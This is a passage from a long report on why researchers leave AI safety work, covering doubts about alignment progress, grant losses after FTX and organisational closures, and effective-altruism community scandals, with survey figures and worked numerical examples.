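Many of their colleagues accept that current models behave better than people once feared but still think the hardest part lies ahead. Leike says alignment today is on "easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, agrees that the crucial problem will be supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, expects many methods to stop working once AI systems reach that level, though methods that use AI to supervise AI have done better than he expected.

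Another objection is that companies may not use a solution even if one exists. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce it to 7%. Someone who left because the risk had fallen might therefore be giving up the work that was supposed to lower it.

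Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, took a middle position in June 2026. He told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would still work for superhuman systems. This seems the most defensible reading of the argument so far, since good behavior in existing models is a reason for more hope, but the disagreement is about models nobody has tested.

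Garriga-Alonso pointed out that people whose jobs depend on alignment being unsolved have an incentive to believe it is unsolved. Leike and Hubinger are in that position, but they also work for a company that benefits if people think its models are manageable. We can't tell from either incentive whether their arguments are right.

### Doubt among people who stayed

Doubt is common among people who haven't left. The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, recruiting almost all of them through a post on LessWrong. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, and tended to think that existing projects left important approaches unexplored.

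Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped lead an organization. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood as well as people on training programs. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response, which may have attracted some people with no strong feelings about the subject. But the LessWrong post would have missed researchers who don't read the site, and nobody can tell from the results whether those researchers were more optimistic.

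AE Studio favors neglected approaches to alignment, so it had an interest in finding that researchers wanted more of them. Its respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluating models, and least enthusiastic about theory. Berg and colleagues suspect that people prefer the first two because they can make visible progress in them, much as Wentworth argued. The ranking fits equally well with researchers choosing the subjects they think most useful.

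The survey is weak evidence on whether doubt makes people leave, because its respondents had all stayed. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 researchers think the field is off track, and that 6% of them leave in a year, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 949 who remain, 658 are doubters, or 69%. If doubt had no effect on who left, the share would be 70%. A survey of those who remain would therefore look almost the same whether doubt had doubled the risk of leaving or had no effect on it.

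Measuring that effect would require asking people what they believe and checking a year or two later who has left. The question would also have to be more specific, because someone who thinks the field is off track for lack of people has a reason to stay, and someone who expects the field to succeed may still think their own project is worthless.

The survey is also more than two years old, and opinion has probably become more varied since. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that the work is 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time, although its writer has become less worried about the overall risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models are becoming better aligned, but not quickly enough to match the rising stakes. Others have become gloomier. *Have we already lost?* (2026) points to weaker company safety policies and faster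 AI progress, neither of which better alignment research alone would fix.

### Changing the work instead of leaving

A team can respond to disappointing research by changing its goals. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes the change and reports that complete explanations have proved difficult to achieve. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

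The team lowered its hopes for one kind of result and kept working on safety. It is too soon to know whether anyone will leave over the decision. The new work might be less interesting to researchers who joined to understand neural networks for their own sake, but a relief to those who joined to make models safer.

Because Anthropic pays its own researchers, the team could change direction without applying for a new grant. When MIRI also changed its goals, it had less use for some of its researchers' skills, and Demski ended up looking for money. An independent researcher who doubts one project may have to persuade a new funder before changing subject, and the months without income could lead them to leave the field. Funders could reduce that risk by letting people change projects partway through a grant.

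### Good reasons and exhaustion

Doubt is a sound reason to leave if it stands up to criticism and the person can do more good, or live a better life, elsewhere. The case for staying depends on how much more work would reduce the risk, not just on how high the risk is. Suppose one researcher thinks a catastrophe is 90% likely and that doubling the size of the field would reduce this to 89%. Another thinks it is 6% likely and that the same effort would reduce it to 3%. The second researcher has three times as much reason to stay, because they expect the extra work to reduce the risk by three percentage points instead of one.

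Colleagues can make it hard to think clearly about such doubts. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he said so, people asked whether he was more than 99% sure, and if not, whether he should keep working for the sake of the other 1%. The writer accepts that a 1% chance of extinction matters enormously, but thinks people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important. The 1% argument also leaves out how much one more researcher would help and what that person could do instead.

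Exhaustion can also produce doubts, and it is probably easier to mistake for some beliefs than for others. A tired person who feels hopeless about work can easily come to feel that alignment is hopeless, since the two feelings are much alike. Exhaustion less obviously explains a belief that the problem is nearly solved, although someone who badly wants to stop may welcome arguments that they can.

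MIRI's loss of hope in 2020 looks more like a judgment about the research than a symptom of burnout. During the pandemic, many of its researchers had moved to quieter places, where they lived and worked together. They reported surprisingly large benefits, and research felt faster. MIRI described dropping its 2017 program as the biggest change of direction to come out of this better way of working. Soares also gave specific reasons that others could dispute. MIRI was describing its own staff, some of whom may have felt worse than it reported, but general exhaustion does not fit the account well.

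If long hours had caused Kwa's doubts, six months of part-time work might have eased them, but Kwa still left, and an outside researcher found flaws in the same project. Demski's case is more mixed. Years at MIRI had left Demski with "a somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive research, which gets little outside feedback and has no clear route to affecting the world. But Demski still wanted to continue the research in public, and general burnout would more likely have reduced that interest too.

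Repeated surveys could help show whether researchers' doubts come from exhaustion or from evidence. Every three months, researchers could complete a short exhaustion scale and rate their agreement with three statements: that the field will solve alignment in time, that it is working on the right problems, and that it needs more people. If one person's exhaustion rose before their doubts did, while rested colleagues on the same project stayed confident, exhaustion would be a likely cause. If many people, tired or not, changed their answers soon after an important result, they were probably responding to evidence.

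At the start of a project, a researcher could write down which results would be a reason to stop. If they get those results while exhausted, they can rely on a decision they made in better health. If they want to stop sooner, they can ask a critic outside the team to examine their reasons, because an exhausted person's argument may still be correct.

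## Losing a job or grant when money runs out

Researchers who are healthy and still believe in their work can lose the money to do it. This displacement is mainly a risk outside the frontier labs, where most safety work depends on grants. It becomes attrition only if researchers have to take work outside AI safety before they find another grant or safety job.

### Who has the money and who can ask for it

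The funders in Manifund's November 2026 table expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times what they gave in 2025. Only six of the 13 funders take general applications, and they expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving's grant to the research organization Resolution is larger, at $160 million. Coefficient invites applications for certain kinds of work, such as training programs and events, but usually finds grantees through its own research.

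Several of the six open funders also get money from Coefficient or its main donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in its main 2026 round. He also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, where several donors share a group of evaluators. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes small grants, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. An applicant refused by one of these funders may still persuade another, but a large loss to Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune would hurt several of them at once.

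A recommendation for a grant doesn't guarantee payment. The chief executive of SFF's partner organization said that some applications its evaluators recommended in 2026 did not get money through it. SFF also withdrew a recommended grant to John Wentworth, the critic of research on easy problems, three days after publishing it, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable.

Nonprofits find it harder to raise money for general costs than for specific research, according to Apart Research, which runs weekend research contests and remote fellowships. In a reply to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, a 2025 EA Forum post, Apart said several foundations would pay for a particular research project. But for the salaries of people who run programs, it depended mostly on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small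 grants to individuals and new projects.

A reserve gives an organization time to replace a lost donor. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) aims to keep enough money to operate for 12 months. Apart launched its public appeal with only weeks of funding left, and said that other, unnamed safety organizations also faced sudden drops in funding.

### From a refused grant to another career

Marta, the invented researcher with a six-month grant, applies for a second one in month four. The funder rejects her just as the first grant ends, when she has three months of savings. She applies to another funder, which also rejects her eight weeks later. With one month of savings left, she accepts a software job. If a third funder offers her a grant two weeks later, she must decide whether to quit a job she has just started.

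Under a rule that allows a six-month gap, Marta was displaced but had not left the field until she took the software job. EA Funds, which runs several grant programs, warns of the same danger, since applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job. A PhD on AI safety would keep someone in the field, so choosing a PhD isn't always attrition.

Grant decision times vary widely. BlueDot takes about 12 days to decide on a career transition grant, while EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund aims for six to eight weeks and warns that decisions may take longer. In 2023 one applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that they had applied at the end of April, sent two emails over the next four months and received no reply. The fund apologized. A refusal in the first week would have let the applicant spend those months looking elsewhere.

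The number of funders matters as well as their speed. If each funder independently had a 20% chance of funding Marta, applying to two would give her a 36% chance of at least one grant, and applying to five would give her a 67% chance. If the five tended to make the same decisions, her chance would be closer to 20%.

Employees of an organization that closes are usually in a better position than Marta. They may get some notice, and they have colleagues who can recommend them. But fellows and contractors who aren't listed on the organization's staff page can lose their mentors and income at the same time.

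### The collapse of FTX as a loss of funding

The largest sudden loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had launched only that February. By the end of June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. The fund had also set aside more than $100 million for over 100 outside "regrantors" to grant as they chose, and they had used about $31 million of it by mid-June.

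The fund made 119 grants of less than $50,000 each, which together came to about $2 million, or 1.5% of the money. More than 30 grants of various sizes supported individuals who were training or changing careers. Losing $30,000 could be more serious for someone who had left a job to do this than a much larger loss would be for an established organization.

One of the fund's regrantors found a law student who was interested in biosecurity but had an offer from a law firm. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and the student took it instead of the job. The funder chose this example as a success story, and it concerned biosecurity, but people changing careers to work on AI could face the same choice. Those who turned down a job for a grant risked having neither if the money then disappeared.

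On 10 November the FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned. In a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they said it looked as if the fund would be unable to honor many of its grant commitments. The June figures don't show how much grantees were still owed, because the fund kept making grants for four more months.

Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it, because FTX's bankruptcy estate could try to recover past donations to repay customers and other creditors. A researcher who had spent a grant on rent could not easily give it back. Months after the collapse, The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described people who had no funding, feared having to repay a grant or felt that keeping it might be wrong.

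The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could afford to return its funding from FTX. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), it had received $1.25 million, had spent little of it and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, minus legal and administrative costs.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had received about $4 million from FTX and spent almost all of it before FTX collapsed. It offered the FTX estate a settlement worth a large share of Lightcone's assets and cash, but the estate rejected it without a counteroffer. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It survived, and in 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. If Lightcone had closed in 2023, observers might now say the field could not support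 it.

People with small grants probably faced less legal danger than they feared. A commenter on *habryka's Quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, cited court papers from a settlement between the FTX estate and Effective Ventures, a charity that had received FTX money and passed some of it on. According to those papers, suing many of the smaller recipients would have cost more than it was worth. But grantees did not know this in November 2022, when they had to decide whether to spend their money or look for a job.

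### Who stepped in after FTX

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the collapse still affected people who depended on Open Philanthropy for funding. In a statement that month, Open Philanthropy said it would have to fund a smaller share of a larger pool of applicants. Its own resources had also fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. It paused most new grants for AI, biosecurity and EA community-building for about a month, but honored existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. A researcher with no connection to FTX could therefore have run out of money while waiting for its decision.

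Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people whose FTX money had never arrived and from people who wanted to set theirs aside for creditors. It let other donors contribute at least six figures to the effort or take on some of the applications themselves. It eventually gave individual Future Fund grantees $753,162 for career transitions, and listed its support for affected organizations separately.

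That sum would have supported about 20 people if the average grant was $37,500, the amount the Future Fund gave Thomas Kwa for AI safety research before Kwa joined MIRI. Open Philanthropy doesn't list the recipients or what they did next, and a "career transition" could have meant leaving AI safety or moving to another job in the field.

A commenter on the November statement suggested giving grantees three months' money while they looked for something else, without necessarily rescuing their projects. This seems a sensible way to limit attrition, since the field may want to keep a researcher even if a funder no longer wants to pay for their project. Another commenter worried that grantees might not find new funders in time, and that people might hesitate to start projects without a safety net.

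Nobody appears to have published a count of people who left AI safety because they lost FTX funding. Anyone counting them would have to separate them from people who left because they lost trust in the community after the scandal.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, spent 19 years studying humanity's long-term prospects, including the dangers of advanced AI. It closed on 16 April 2024 because of a dispute with the university, and a new donor could not have saved it. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

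The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* summarizes a similar account by Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute for many years. A final report quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* compares the institute to a fish that had outgrown its hole in a reef and upset its neighbors. Oxford called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's work, but its short statement barely explained why the institute closed.

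The institute's best-known researchers found new places to work. Bostrom founded a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Toby Ord moved within Oxford to the AI Governance Initiative, and Sandberg joined the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Ord clearly stayed in AI safety, while Bostrom and Sandberg work on a wider range of questions about the future. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside FHI, had already become independent and was another possible employer for people with similar interests.

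These are the destinations of a few famous people, and FHI published no list of where everyone else went. The closing date also gives a poor idea of when people left. The institute made no new hires for more than three years, so it would have shrunk whenever someone resigned or a contract ended. A researcher who left in 2021 might therefore have been displaced by the same dispute.

### Closures and a near-closure in 2025

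Three small nonprofits ran short of money in 2025 because they could not persuade enough funders to support them, even though the field as a whole had money.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that traditional donors had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. It did not find the money, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was closing after two years. Kraus hoped to keep publishing similar analyses independently. Several colleagues finished projects in the last week, including a cost estimate for CAIP's proposed law, but the announcement does not mention their next jobs.

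Lack of funding was the immediate cause of the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP) closure, though CAIP had also made some hiring mistakes. One EA Forum commenter had heard that a major funder withdrew and others followed. Another replied that several funders who were willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered funding CAIP and declined for their own reasons. If the second account is right, having more funders might not have saved CAIP.

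Arkose tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in safety research, and held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback right after the call, so about 41% of everyone it spoke to are known to have said this. Arkose applied to all the major funders for this kind of work and got little or no feedback. Its staff decided to close it and "pursue other options".

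Apart Research came close to closing because its funding was due to run out in June 2025. It asked for $954,800 to pay eight full-time staff and cover other costs for 12 months, about 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. With $238,700, it could continue its research and events for three months. With only $120,000, it would have to cut staff and all its programs.

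In its reply on the EA Forum, Apart blamed slow decisions, the small number of possible funders, and its own forecasts. It had expected funding to keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024, and was confident of another LTFF grant after performing well on the last one. By Apart's account, its application was the second-highest rated by the LTFF grantmaker who handled it, but the LTFF did not have enough money to fund it. The LTFF had given $5–6 million a year through 2024, but Manifund lists only $1.2 million for 2025.

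Apart Research survived, and in a later update it described a reorganization in which its co-founder Esben Kran became chairman and interim chief executive. He was to find a replacement while also building a for-profit AI security company. Apart later sought donations, saying it was operating at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants. It is unclear whether all eight staff kept their jobs.

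| Organization | Date | Main cause | People affected | Known destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | November 2022 | Collapse of its donor | Its whole team, and an unknown number of grantees | Unknown for most grantees |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Early to late 2023 | Had spent its FTX money | Unknown | The organization survived |
| Future of Humanity Institute | April 2024 | Dispute with its university | All remaining staff, number unknown | Bostrom, Ord and Sandberg found related work; others unknown |
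| Center for AI Policy | 2025 | Could not raise money | At least four staff | Kraus planned to keep writing; others unknown |
| Arkose | 2025 | Could not raise money | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apart Research | 2025 | Funding about to run out | Eight full-time jobs at risk | The organization survived; individual outcomes mostly unknown |

MIRI's Agent Foundations team isn't in the table because its members lost their jobs when MIRI's leaders lost faith in the research.

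### Why junior staff are hard to trace

Displacement may be more harmful than the known destinations suggest, because prominent people are easier to trace. Anyone can quickly find out where Bostrom works from his public biography, but an operations assistant on a one-year contract may have no page after the institute's website disappears. If the assistant takes a job at a hospital, nobody in AI safety has much reason to notice.

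Senior researchers are also more likely to be rehired, because funders know them and other organizations want to be associated with them. The three best-known people in a group of 12 could all find safety jobs while the other nine left the field. As with the fellowship surveys, someone would have to trace the rest to find this out. Looking up more famous people would not help much, since they are the most likely to have stayed.

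Organizations that survive are also easier to follow. Lightcone still publishes accounts of its troubles, while a closed nonprofit has no staff left to answer questions. Funders could partly fix this by paying any grantee that closes to contact all its former staff, fellows and contractors six and 12 months later. For a group the size of Apart's, that would take a few hours.

### Whether money still drives people out

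By late 2026 many organizations had far more money than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces similar growth at another research nonprofit. Organizations like these can hire people who lose jobs elsewhere, so a closure is probably less likely to push a good researcher out of the field now than it was after FTX collapsed.

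Small grants have also become more common. BlueDot had made 1,276 by the start of November, nearly all of them in 2026, while the LTFF made 100 to 200 a year at its peak. But BlueDot's grants averaged about $7,200, compared with about $43,000 for the LTFF's since 2017. At the $5,000 a month that Möhn wanted before he left the field, $7,200 would last about six weeks. Some of BlueDot's grants were also for biosecurity or for events and travel. BlueDot offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000, but these are for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, so a researcher whose second grant has just ended may not be an obvious candidate.

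The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* says that the field had many more funders than in 2017 and that the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable. Grants to individuals had also taken a disproportionate amount of time and created legal complications for the charity that housed the fund. Researchers without an employer may therefore be harder to fund even when there is plenty of money.

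EA Funds thinks that the field now lacks organizations more than money, and that many large funders don't make grants as small as $25,000. If a fifth of the 2,250 fellows likely in 2026 needed a $43,000 grant afterward, the total would be about $19 million, or roughly 1% of that year's expected giving. Funders could afford this, but someone would have to read the applications, and each fellow would need a worthwhile project and probably a mentor.

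Competition for small grants is still intense. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a new program at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, or 6%. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 that they considered good enough got nothing in that round, though some of those applicants may have had jobs or found money elsewhere. This shortfall is better evidence that money is scarce than the low acceptance rate alone. The Future Fund accepted only 4% of more than 1,700 applications to its open call in 2022, when it was trying to spend money quickly, and many of those proposals fell outside its main interests.

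Future funding growth depends partly on the value of AI companies. TNW reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that Anthropic's founders and employees and the OpenAI Foundation together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, which could produce $37 billion in giving a year. Much of this wealth is tied to the companies' valuations. If those fell sharply, nonprofits could lose donations just as frontier labs stopped hiring, leaving researchers who lost their jobs with fewer places to go. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy was able to help partly because its money came from a different source.

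A shortage of total funding currently seems unlikely to be the main reason experienced researchers leave AI safety. Delays and gaps between grants probably do push out some independent researchers, recent fellows, and staff whose work funders don't favor. Grantmaking.ai could check this by asking the July round's funded applicants, and those who were endorsed but not funded, what they are doing a year later. Because the groups are small, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 90% of one group still in the field against 65% of the other. A difference that large would be strong evidence that refusing to fund good applicants often causes them to leave the field.

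## Leaving after community scandals

When FTX collapsed, some researchers lost their grants and many effective altruists lost trust in the movement's leaders. Some of them stopped calling themselves effective altruists. This disaffiliation doesn't have to lead to attrition, because a safety researcher can leave the EA community and continue the same research.

People who leave the AI safety community are more likely to leave the field too when their friends, housemates, employer and funder all belong to that community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where young researchers can train, find funding and publish without going outside it. If one of them accused a well-connected colleague of harassment, avoiding that colleague could mean moving out of a shared house, skipping the conference where employers meet candidates, and doing without a reference from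 mutual friends. The researcher might leave the field while still believing in the work.

The same ties can keep unhappy people in the community. A commenter under *I no longer feel comfortable in EA* had felt uncomfortable in EA since discovering it three years earlier, but stayed involved. The commenter, who worked in AI safety, thought staying connected to EA was probably more useful in that field than in global health.

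### The main events

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi wrote that her experience at Leverage Research, a Bay Area organization that studied psychology and had helped run early EA conferences, did her lasting harm. She said colleagues there used intense psychological techniques on one another. An inquiry by Leverage concluded in 2022 that a few former members had very bad experiences.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, responded with an account of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Taylor thought secrecy and constant fear of AI had contributed to several mental health crises, including her own. Some people who knew the organizations agreed with parts of her account. Others thought her comparison with Leverage was unfair, or placed more blame on a circle of acquaintances outside both organizations. No independent investigation appears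 to have settled the question.

A year after FTX went bankrupt, a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Effective altruists then argued about whether their leaders had ignored warnings about him. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that he had felt too intimidated to share his concerns about FTX more widely. He considers this one of the worst mistakes of his career.

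In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to EA had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. It did not name most of the accused men, so readers could not check most of the accounts or hear the men's replies. One man recognized himself in the article, apologized and resigned from the board of the British charity Effective Ventures.

Seven months later, Ben Pace of Lightcone published complaints by two former staff of Nonlinear, a small organization that helped start AI safety projects. The two had lived and traveled with its founders, Emerson Spartz and Kat Woods. They alleged that they were badly paid and isolated, and that the founders had pressed them to break the law on errands. The founders denied the main allegations and threatened to sue. Habryka, Pace's colleague, argued that the founders should publish any clear proof they had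 that the claims were false. In December the founders published a long rebuttal with messages and other documents. Readers disagreed about how much of the original story it disproved, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

### Surveys after FTX

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* cover 1,312 people who answered in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the EA community 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. About 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly.

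Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's principles, compared with 58% who had concerns about the organizations that run and support the community. Someone who distrusts the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) but still accepts the argument for working on AI has little reason to quit that work.

Most of these respondents came from the annual EA survey, but only 28% of those who completed it were willing to answer the questions about FTX, so self-selection could have skewed the results in either direction. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA*, a post introducing the survey evidence, concluded that the collapse had little effect on feelings about EA overall, but one commenter was shocked that about a third of the community had lost trust in its leaders.

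A second survey, announced in *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023), ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 and had 398 respondents. In this survey, 39% were less engaged with EA than a year earlier, 29% were more engaged and 31% reported no change. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further since 2022, though majorities still trusted both. About 41% agreed that EA had a leadership vacuum.

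The survey also asked what people had stopped doing.

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
| Stopped using online EA spaces | 7% |
| Permanently stopped promoting EA projects or ideas | 6% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 6% |
| Stopped working on any EA projects | 4% |
| Stopped donating to EA projects | 3% |

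About seven times as many people had stopped calling themselves effective altruists as had stopped working on EA projects. Some of the 4% (about 17 people) who reported stopping work on EA projects may have kept the same AI safety job but no longer thought of it as an EA project. But the survey probably missed most people who had left completely, so the true number who stopped was probably higher.

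Scandals were only one source of discontent. Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 22% named the way EA chooses its causes as a very important reason, 20% named its leadership, and 19% named problems of diversity and inclusion. Scandals came next at 18%, and 16% thought EA focused too much on AI, extinction risks or the long-term future. About 40 people (13%) named FTX specifically, while 3% named harassment scandals and 1% named Nonlinear. These percentages cover only people who had a complaint, so they overstate how common each complaint was in the whole community.

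The latest wave is the 2024 EA Survey, which was still open in mid-December that year, according to the discussion under *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024). It had about 2,000 respondents.

| When people answered | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all answers | 7.16 |
| 2022, only answers after 7 November | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

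Satisfaction seems to have fallen for about a year after FTX and then mostly recovered. The low point comes from the smallest sample, which organizers recruited through fewer channels, so the fall and the recovery may both have been smaller than they look. However, satisfaction also fell by about 0.4 points among people whose answers researchers could match across the first two surveys.

An average rating can also recover because unhappy people leave. Suppose 800 people in a community rate it 8 and 200 rate it 4, for an average of 7.2. If half of the unhappy group leaves, the average rises to almost 7.6, although nobody has become happier. New members also raise the average. In the 2024 survey, people who had joined that year gave an average of 7.55, while those who had joined before 2010 gave 6.25.

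Respondents to the 2024 survey had already stayed through two years of bad news. About 86% thought they were likely to still be involved in three years, 9% gave even odds and 5% thought it unlikely.

Activity figures can hide departures, because a scandal can raise activity. *Moving on from the EA Forum*, by a departing member of the forum's staff, says that engagement spiked after FTX and then declined, and that drama attracted the most engagement and the worst comments. CEA reports that engagement with its programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943. The figures don't distinguish people who came back from newcomers, so the same growth could have occurred even if many earlier members had left permanently.

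Asking people about their acquaintances could reveal some of the missing departures. In one forum discussion, a writer reported knowing three to five people who had devoted themselves to EA for years, become disillusioned and drifted away without explaining why. They made up about 2% of the roughly 150 to 250 effective altruists the writer knew. The writer was thinking of recent contacts, so the count may have missed others.

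### Three farewells

*On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"* announces a break with EA by someone who had become more involved in AI safety professionally. The writer felt that EA's enemies had been defining it for about two and a half years, and did not want to be associated with a movement that they didn't support and that society viewed negatively. Apart from EA's reputation, the writer also rejected much of its philosophy, had few friends in the movement, and thought there were more fulfilling ways to spend time than reading the forum.

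The writer still planned to donate 10% of their income, so Benjamin Todd's 2020 estimates would have counted this person as still involved.

Holly Elmore's *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* is angrier and has less to do with scandal. Elmore organized EA groups at Harvard and worked at Rethink Priorities, then left that job to campaign for a halt to advanced AI development, and now runs PauseAI US. She thinks EA has become too close to the AI companies, and that many of its members want to work at the labs when they should be opposing them.

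Elmore also sees money as a factor, and believes that Open Philanthropy refused to consider a pause in 2023 because it was serving Anthropic's interests. One commenter offered the more ordinary explanation that people disagree about how well a pause campaign would work, how much useful safety work labs can do, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement went deeper and that effective altruists dismissed a pause mainly to protect their reputation with the industry.

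The break was painful for her, since EA had been "kind of my extended family". In *You can just leave EA*, she tells readers that real friends will remain friends without the label, and that people can continue the conversations anywhere. Funding is the one tie she admits is hard to give up. She thinks accepting a grant makes the recipient partly responsible for what the funder does, so some people may be better off without the money.

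Habryka left the EA Forum in 2025. He was unhappy about FTX, but in his farewell he complained mainly that a closed group of leaders and one large foundation had too much control, and that arguments on the forum no longer changed anything. A count of departures from EA would include him, although he still runs LessWrong and has since gained influence, through Lightcone Commons, over who can afford to work on AI safety.

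All three kept working on the dangers of AI. That may not be typical, since junior staff who leave are less likely to write a farewell and are harder to trace.

### Leaving AI safety itself

Public breaks with AI safety itself are harder to find. One example is *Why I am no longer thinking about/working on AI safety* (Koch, 2024), which begins by questioning the ideal future that rationalists and effective altruists are supposed to want, with no suffering and as much happiness as possible. Koch asks readers to imagine that everyone could stop suffering now. Koch is objecting to the purpose of the work, so better behavior in the community would not have answered the objection.

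Survey results hint that scandals have not driven large numbers of people away from AI safety, although many of the respondents who prioritized AI risk did not have jobs in the field. In December 2022, people who gave high priority to AI and other long-term risks were less concerned about the crisis than people who favored causes such as global poverty, and they trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more. In 2024, people who gave AI risk a high priority were also more satisfied with the community, though they were about as likely as others to expect to stay.

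The most engaged people in EA were more worried than others about its organizations and leaders, and more likely to say that FTX had harmed their mental health. This group probably includes many of the community's AI safety workers. Highly engaged people had more reason to be upset than occasional attendees, but also more to lose by leaving.

People who suffer harassment or mistreatment may be much more likely to leave than bystanders, but a general survey would probably include few of them. If a scandal directly affected 10 people in a field of 1,000 and half of them left, attrition would rise by only 0.5 percentage points, even though five people would have lost their careers because of how others treated them. Case records from employers and community health staff would be more useful for studying this group than another satisfaction survey, provided that the people concerned agreed to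 share them.

### Newcomers without community ties

Newer entrants to AI safety often have little connection to EA. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety, and local groups that have dropped EA from their names. In its lightly fictionalized account of one group's retreat, only three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, whereas the writer would once have expected about 70%. A talk about earning money to give away drew questions that a general audience might ask. The writer had also met people who had finished an introductory AI safety course but seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction.

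A security engineer from a bank who lives with a partner outside the field and has never been to an EA conference has less to lose in a community scandal. The engineer would probably have read about FTX as business news. If the engineer later learned that an EA leader had behaved badly, they wouldn't have to give up an identity or avoid a circle of friends.

The protection is only partial. Newcomers can have a bad employer like anyone else, and the Nonlinear complaints were about a workplace. Many newcomers also depend on funders with roots in EA, and outsiders may associate them with the movement even if they never joined it. Shared beliefs and friendships help some people stay through a dull project or a failed grant application, so newcomers could be less likely to leave over a scandal but more likely to leave for a better salary. Nobody appears to have compared the two groups.

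### Did the field lose its best critics?

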